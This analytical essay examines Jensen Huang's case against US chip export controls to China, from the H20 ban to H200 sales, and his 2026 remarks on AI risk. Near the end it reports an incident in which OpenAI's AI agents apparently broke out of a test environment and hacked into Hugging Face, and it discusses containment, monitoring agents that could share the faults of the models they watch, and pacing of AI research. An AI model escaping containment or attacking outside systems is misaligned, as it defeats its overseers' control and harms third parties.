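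The argument also assumes that Nvidia's presence would stop a Chinese platform from growing, and that Chinese companies could make enough chips to export that platform. Finally, it assumes that the world's choice of platform matters more to the United States than how much computing China has. Officials who think that computing itself brings military or scientific power could accept the first four steps and still support the controls.

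At Computex, Huang told reporters that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% under Biden, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). This supports his account of what happens when Nvidia can sell only weaker chips. But software habits change more slowly than sales. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* includes an estimate that about 75% of the chips training models in Chinese data centers still used CUDA.

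### What the H20 ban cost Nvidia

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia's notice to the securities regulator said the license requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer (NVIDIA, 2025). The requirement also covered any chip with the H20's memory or connection speeds, and Huang told Thompson there was "not much left to cut" from the Hopper design.

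He then gave four figures for the damage, which Nvidia's results, published nine days later, make it possible to check.

- He said that Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion. In April, Nvidia had warned of a charge of "up to approximately" that much. NVIDIA (2025) finally booked $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some materials. The charge covered commitments to suppliers as well as inventory.
- He said it had walked away from $15 billion of sales. Nvidia failed to ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next, for a total of $10.5 billion. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said there were further orders but did not give their value, so $15 billion is plausible but unconfirmed.
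- He guessed that the lost taxes were "probably" $3 billion. At Nvidia's expected tax rate of 16.5%, even $15 billion of pure profit would yield only $2.5 billion. With a profit margin of 60%, roughly that of the whole company, the income tax would be about $1.5 billion. Huang may have applied the 21% federal rate to sales instead of profit, which gives $3.15 billion.
- He said that the Chinese market "is about $50 billion a year". Kress described this as a forecast of what the market would grow to. It is also the size of the whole market, which Nvidia would have had to share with Huawei and others. Before the ban, Nvidia's H20 business was heading for about $30 billion a year.

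Huang's figures were too high where they can be checked, but the loss was still very large. Nvidia grew despite it, with revenue for the quarter up 69% from a year earlier to $44.1 billion. The company expected $45 billion in the next quarter even without the H20.

### The case for the ban

Supporters of the ban agreed with Huang that reasoning models had greatly increased the need for inference, and for that reason they considered the H20 dangerous. The chip is poor for training, but its fast memory suits decode, the stage of inference that generates output. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the H20 at 20% faster than the prohibited H100 for inference in *The H20 Problem*, published just before the ban became public. Developers also use inference to generate training data, and Somala argued in *Ban the H20* that the controls had concentrated on training hardware and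 overlooked this.

IFP counted pending orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for 1.3 million H20s, which would have more than doubled China's stock. Huawei could not replace them. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He added that China was "catching up quickly". IFP estimated that Huawei's best chip, the 910C, had about 60% of the H100's inference performance. Huawei's supply had relied partly on chips that TSMC made for shell companies and on memory stockpiled before controls took effect. Huang told investors that the assumption that China cannot make AI chips was "clearly wrong". He was right, but critics argued that China could not make enough of them.

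Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), who had earlier worked on AI at the Pentagon, gave the fullest reply to the platform argument. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that computing was America's largest single advantage over China in AI. He cited a vice-president at Tencent's cloud unit, who had called the shortage of GPUs its most severe problem, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that money was never the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

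Allen also argued that China would build its own chips whatever Washington did. China came to dominate solar cells with no American controls on the equipment, and its electric car industry grew with Tesla's help. The memory maker YMTC put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology in 2019, when no significant controls applied to it. Allen accepted that earlier American sanctions, beginning with those on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, had made Beijing keener on self-reliance, though that did not in itself make China able to build a chip industry.

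Allen's account of Huawei's history is especially awkward for Huang. Huawei launched an AI chip made on TSMC's 7-nanometer process in 2019, the year before Nvidia sold one. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, which helped Nvidia, among other companies. In August 2025 Allen said that Huawei would be a "much more significant threat to Nvidia" without the export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025).

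Allen's weakest argument is a thought experiment about selling China nuclear submarines. He argued that China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own, and he doubted that selling it chips would reduce its efforts to make its own either. But the platform argument is about outside developers, and submarines have none. Chinese programmers who can buy Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep using CUDA even while their government pays for an alternative.

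Huang said that anyone who thought banning the H20 would cut off China's ability to do AI was "deeply uninformed". Allen also didn't expect controls to do that. In March he had written in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that they could at best slow China's efforts. The two disagreed about whether a few years' delay was worth the risk of a stronger rival later. In 2025 the delay was much easier to demonstrate than the emergence of a rival platform abroad.

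### Controlling the machines instead

Thompson's idea of controlling chipmaking machines instead of chips would address Huang's worry better than unrestricted trade would. If China cannot make good chips in large numbers, it cannot export a rival platform, and its developers would meanwhile stay with CUDA. The idea would not address concerns about how much computing China has now.

Thompson exaggerated when he said that Washington was giving China all the equipment it wanted. The first Trump administration had blocked China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on chips. Allen thinks this is a large part of the reason SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was stuck at 7 nanometers. He considers the equipment controls the most important of all, but he also wanted controls on chips.

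Thompson relayed a theory that equipment makers got better treatment because they had lobbied in Washington for years. Huang replied that Nvidia had only "a handful" of people there, while most companies its size had hundreds. He did not take a position on the equipment itself.

### From the H20 ban to the H200

In July the administration said it would allow H20 sales again. According to Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair*, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, presented this as part of trade talks with China and as a way to hold back Huawei. He had thus adopted a version of Huang's argument. John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, objected that the H20 had helped companies like DeepSeek to rise.

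The US government granted the licenses in August on the unusual condition that it receive 15% of the revenue. A letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, which a reader copied below Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*, noted that Nvidia had shipped no H20s to China since the ban. On the $15 billion of sales that Huang had mentioned, the government's share would be $2.25 billion, more than the income tax those sales would probably have brought in. But the payment did not address the official reason for the restriction, which was that the chip could be used in a supercomputer.

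By then Beijing was an obstacle too. At the end of July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Export control expert Jimmy Goodrich* (2025), Goodrich had said that Chinese AI companies wanted the best chips from anywhere, while Xi Jinping wanted self-sufficiency and a dozen Chinese GPU makers wanted customers. Beijing's resistance is good evidence for Allen's view. American permission was not enough to put Nvidia's chips back into Chinese data centers, so the platform argument depends on Beijing's cooperation as well as Washington's.

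Huang kept making his case, including at CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025) on 3 December, the day after Allen's testimony. On 8 December Trump approved sales of the H200, with the government's cut rising to 25%. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) rated the H200 as generally more capable than Huawei's 910C. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) attributes the approval to months of lobbying by Huang and places it after a summit between Trump and Xi.

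Trump still refused to allow the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed for China. But the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The H20 is a cut-down H200, and the administration had blocked it eight months before approving the full chip. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee in January that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

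## China sales and AI risk in 2026

In January 2026, the US government put Trump's approval of the H200 into practice by reviewing export applications case by case, subject to security conditions. By March, Washington was no longer Nvidia's main obstacle. Thompson asked Huang whether he was surprised that, having won over the Trump administration, he was now "stymied by the Chinese government". Huang told Stratechery that he was not, because China naturally wanted its own technology to develop. He said that while Nvidia was out of the market, Huawei had a record year and five or six Chinese AI chip companies went public.

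Huang cited Huawei's record year as evidence of the harm done by American controls, but it fits Allen's view of Beijing equally well. Huawei also sells phones and network equipment, so its total results are only a rough indicator of how its AI chip business did.

In 2025 Huang's platform argument rested mainly on the number of developers in China, but in March 2026 he put more weight on the open models that Chinese labs release for anyone to download, such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. He wanted American hardware to be ready for these models as they spread to American industry, Southeast Asia and Europe, and he called this probably the most important strategic issue facing the American technology industry. The newer argument needs fewer assumptions, because a handful of labs that tune their models for Huawei's chips could influence buyers all over the world. It still depends on Huawei having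 chips to export.

### The debate with Dwarkesh Patel

In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Huang much harder on China than Thompson had. Patel was undecided about chip sales but liked to argue against his guests. He began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just announced but was withholding from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

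Patel's best point was that American labs reached this level first because they had more computing, so Anthropic could give American companies about a month to repair their software. He cited estimates that China had a tenth of America's computing power. More chips would bring a Chinese equivalent sooner and let an attacker run a million copies of it instead of a thousand. Patel argued that any extra computing helps, but did not claim that China was harmless below some threshold.

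Huang replied that China already had enough computing. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary computing, and that Chinese labs could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, since they had abundant energy and empty data centers. "What do you care about performance per watt for?" he asked. Thompson had raised the same objection a year earlier, when Huang argued that inefficient chips could be too expensive even if they were free.

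Huang's figures for China's chip supply don't fit together well. He said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, without saying which ones or over what period. Kessler, the Commerce official, had expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Later in the debate Huang said that the United States had 100 times as much computing as anywhere else. If that is even roughly right, China's shortage is far worse than Patel suggested. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Huang an "unreliable narrator" who was promoting his own interests.

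Huang was more persuasive about what America would lose. He said it would be a "horrible outcome" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, because models run best on the hardware their developers had in mind. Patel objected that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so nobody is locked in to one chipmaker. Huang answered that moving a model takes a lot of work, and that customers in the Middle East or the global south would choose whatever worked without modification. His answer is fair, since few buyers have engineers who can do that work as Anthropic's can.

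Patel doubted that such customers would want Huawei's chips. He said Huawei would still be selling 7-nanometer chips when Nvidia had reached 1.6 nanometers, and its models would have to suit those chips extraordinarily well to close the gap. Huang said that manufacturing matters less than people think. He said that from Hopper to Blackwell, the transistors had improved by about 75% and the whole system's performance had improved 50-fold, mostly through better design. Huawei can improve its designs too, but if design matters that much, Chinese labs stand to gain a lot by buying Nvidia's chips.

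Patel also asked how Huang could say both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China and that China would do just as well without Nvidia. Huang said people with no better choice take the only one they have. This explains Huawei's sales, but it also implies that Nvidia's chips are better, which was why Patel worried about exporting them. Huang eventually said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" When Patel asked him to acknowledge the potential downside, he named a different one, the loss of the world's second-largest computing market.

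By the end, Huang and Patel were closer than they sounded. Huang said that America should always have the best chips, the most and the first, and that nobody was proposing to ship everything to China. Patel's argument did not require a complete ban either. They still disagreed about how many chips to sell to China and how good those chips should be.

### $2.4 billion of sales, then none

Some H200s or similar chips did reach China. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its data center revenue. A full year at that rate would bring in $9.6 billion, less than a third of what the H20 business was on track to bring in before the 2025 ban and less than a fifth of the $50 billion market that Huang had described to Thompson.

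Though small for Nvidia, these sales could matter to China's AI labs. If the chips were all H200s, at an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 of them. Patel put the computing power of Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half of an H200's, so those 80,000 chips would match 160,000 to 240,000 910Cs. Kessler expected Huawei to make about that many chips in all of 2025, though its output has probably grown since.

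Kress then said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. According to AsiaOne, she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) stressed in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the American licenses were still available. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". His remark is consistent with pressure from either government. There was no public sign by early December that shipments had resumed.

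### Huang's resignation and return

Kress was speaking as interim chief executive because Huang had resigned on 12 November amid reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Jones told investors on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but it did so six days later.

Nvidia announced on 23 November that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him as president, chief executive and director. The board was satisfied with his candor and, after hearing from senior US officials, confident that his return posed "no national security risk". Independent directors would continue their investigation. The board had also set up a committee on national security and export controls and was looking for a chief compliance officer.

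*Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply after Huang left and were up about 34% by midday on the day he returned. Trump, who had publicly asked for Huang's return the day before, said he had "convinced" the board. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang but wanted Nvidia to keep investigating its compliance with export controls.

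This makes the government's assurance harder to assess. The administration licenses Nvidia's exports, was due a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales to China, and had an interest in the stock market's recovery. Other inquiries were still open, and Nolan cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the securities regulator was looking into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors.

### Smuggling, rented chips and the Senate hearing

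On 3 December Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee about export controls. Tim Scott, the Republican chair, cited reports that advanced American chips had been diverted to Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using other such chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators from both parties asked about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, one of whose former executives had an undisclosed relationship with Huang.

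Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, alleged that Huang had "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors to justify selling chips to China. Other lawmakers also accused him of lying about those sales, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* (2026). The investigations that might support or refute these accusations have not finished. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), published the day before the hearing, described Huang as "standing firm" on selling to China.

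The senators were asking for the details on safeguards that Huang had not given Thompson when the two discussed the Gulf. Their questions are also relevant to Huang's claim to Patel that China had plenty of chips. If Chinese companies risked smuggling Nvidia's chips on a large scale, they were probably short of good ones.

For years, American export rules covered where a chip went but not who used it, so Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule addresses the remote use that critics of the Gulf deals had feared. It also has the drawback Huang warned about, because Chinese developers who rent Nvidia's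 chips in Malaysia still write software for CUDA, and restricting their access could push them to other platforms.

Thompson told Huang in 2025 that he agreed with him about chip controls, but in November 2026 he judged that Nvidia had followed the letter of the controls and not their spirit. Nvidia's record of designing chips to fit just under each new limit supports that judgment. The practice was lawful, and Huang never hid it, but it gave Washington little reason to trust Nvidia to look for loopholes on the government's behalf.

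### What Huang said about fear of AI

In May 2025 Huang and Thompson discussed AI and jobs but not the possibility of a catastrophe. In March 2026, when asked what he had learned about Washington, Huang said he was surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated" there and how much they had affected policymakers. He accused them of scaring policymakers with science fiction.

Polls showed that AI was becoming less popular in the United States, and Huang worried that the country could repeat Europe's mistake in the last industrial revolution, when Europeans invented much of the technology but Americans made better use of it. He accepted that some people were sincerely concerned, and distinguished between warning people and frightening them. But he suggested that alarming talk made people sound clever, helped them raise money and sometimes won them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that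 favor the companies that asked for them.

Thompson did not challenge any of this. Motives like these could explain why someone exaggerates a risk, but they aren't evidence of how large the risk is. Huang himself had a larger interest in playing it down, since rules that slowed AI development would probably reduce demand for his chips.

Huang gave a more constructive answer in the Patel debate. He said it was "kind of insane" to imagine an AI agent running around with nobody watching it. He expected thousands of other agents to surround each powerful one and keep it safe, and argued that the startups building these safety agents would need open models, many of them Chinese. But the safety agents would also be AI systems, and if they were built from similar models, they could share the faults they were meant to catch.

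In September Huang discussed AI risk in several interviews. He told CBS that predictions of human extinction within a few years were irresponsible and not based on science (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). Ruberry (2026) reported much the same view in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*.

### "Don't ship the product"

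His fullest account came in an interview with Ezra Klein for the *New York Times*, published on 23 September. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reported that much of it concerned an accident at OpenAI, where AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site on which developers share models. Huang saw two engineering failures by OpenAI. The first was in containment, because testers should isolate agents properly, and the second was in alignment, which he described as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits.

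Huang said companies should not ship products that aren't ready, and that a company that shipped something unsafe could face civil and perhaps criminal liability. If labs claimed that they had no way to contain their experiments, he said, "the answer is that we have ..." That was a strong statement from someone whose company sells to those labs, although he clearly did not believe it would come to that.

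Huang compared this with his own business, saying that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into making models more capable. He expected the labs' proportions to reverse and the computing used for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold. Nvidia would presumably sell them much of that computing. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because engineers can check a chip against a written specification and nobody has one for a general-purpose AI model. Telling a model that something is off limits also does not ensure that it will comply, especially when nobody can check its work.

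Klein also brought up Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had estimated a 10% chance that AI destroys society. Huang called the estimate irresponsible and ungrounded in research, and recalled that Hinton had once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. Huang had made a similar point to Patel, saying that a radiologist's task is to read scans but the job is to care for patients. Hinton's radiology forecast was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about his predictions, but it is weak evidence about whether a very different kind of AI system could escape control. Huang offered no estimate of his own.

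### Pacing and competition

Huang disagreed with people inside the labs mainly about whether the labs could slow down by themselves. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. By the time Klein brought up the letter, more than 1,300 had signed. The signatories said each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

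Huang rejected that, telling Klein that nobody was forcing the labs to ship untested products. He also said it was unheard of for company heads to want exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules to slow down.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown that month, though he opposed a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

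The two sides agree on more than Huang's language suggests. He told Klein that he supported outside safety auditors, which the letter also called for. Both sides think that labs should test much more and that a lab that cannot control its models should stop. Huang had also told Patel that American and Chinese researchers should talk to each other and agree on what not to use AI for, which goes some way toward the letter's international effort.

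Huang relied on the companies' own judgment and the threat of lawsuits to make a lab stop, while Klein doubted that the labs could be trusted to police themselves. Liability works best when the damage is limited and someone can trace it to a company that can pay. It works less well for a catastrophe, or for harm that builds up over several generations of models. If a lab waits three months while its rivals carry on, it also bears the whole loss from waiting, but everyone shares the benefit. This is the usual argument for a rule that binds all the labs, though Huang could reasonably worry that the largest labs could afford to comply more easily than new ones.

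Huang took competitive pressure between countries seriously. When Patel asked how America would stay ahead if it sold chips to China, he said, "We're racing as fast as we can." The same pressure seems to apply to the companies doing the racing. Export controls, which Amodei supports, also affect how safely an American lab can wait 90 days, because waiting is safer if its Chinese competitors are a year behind than if they are two months behind.
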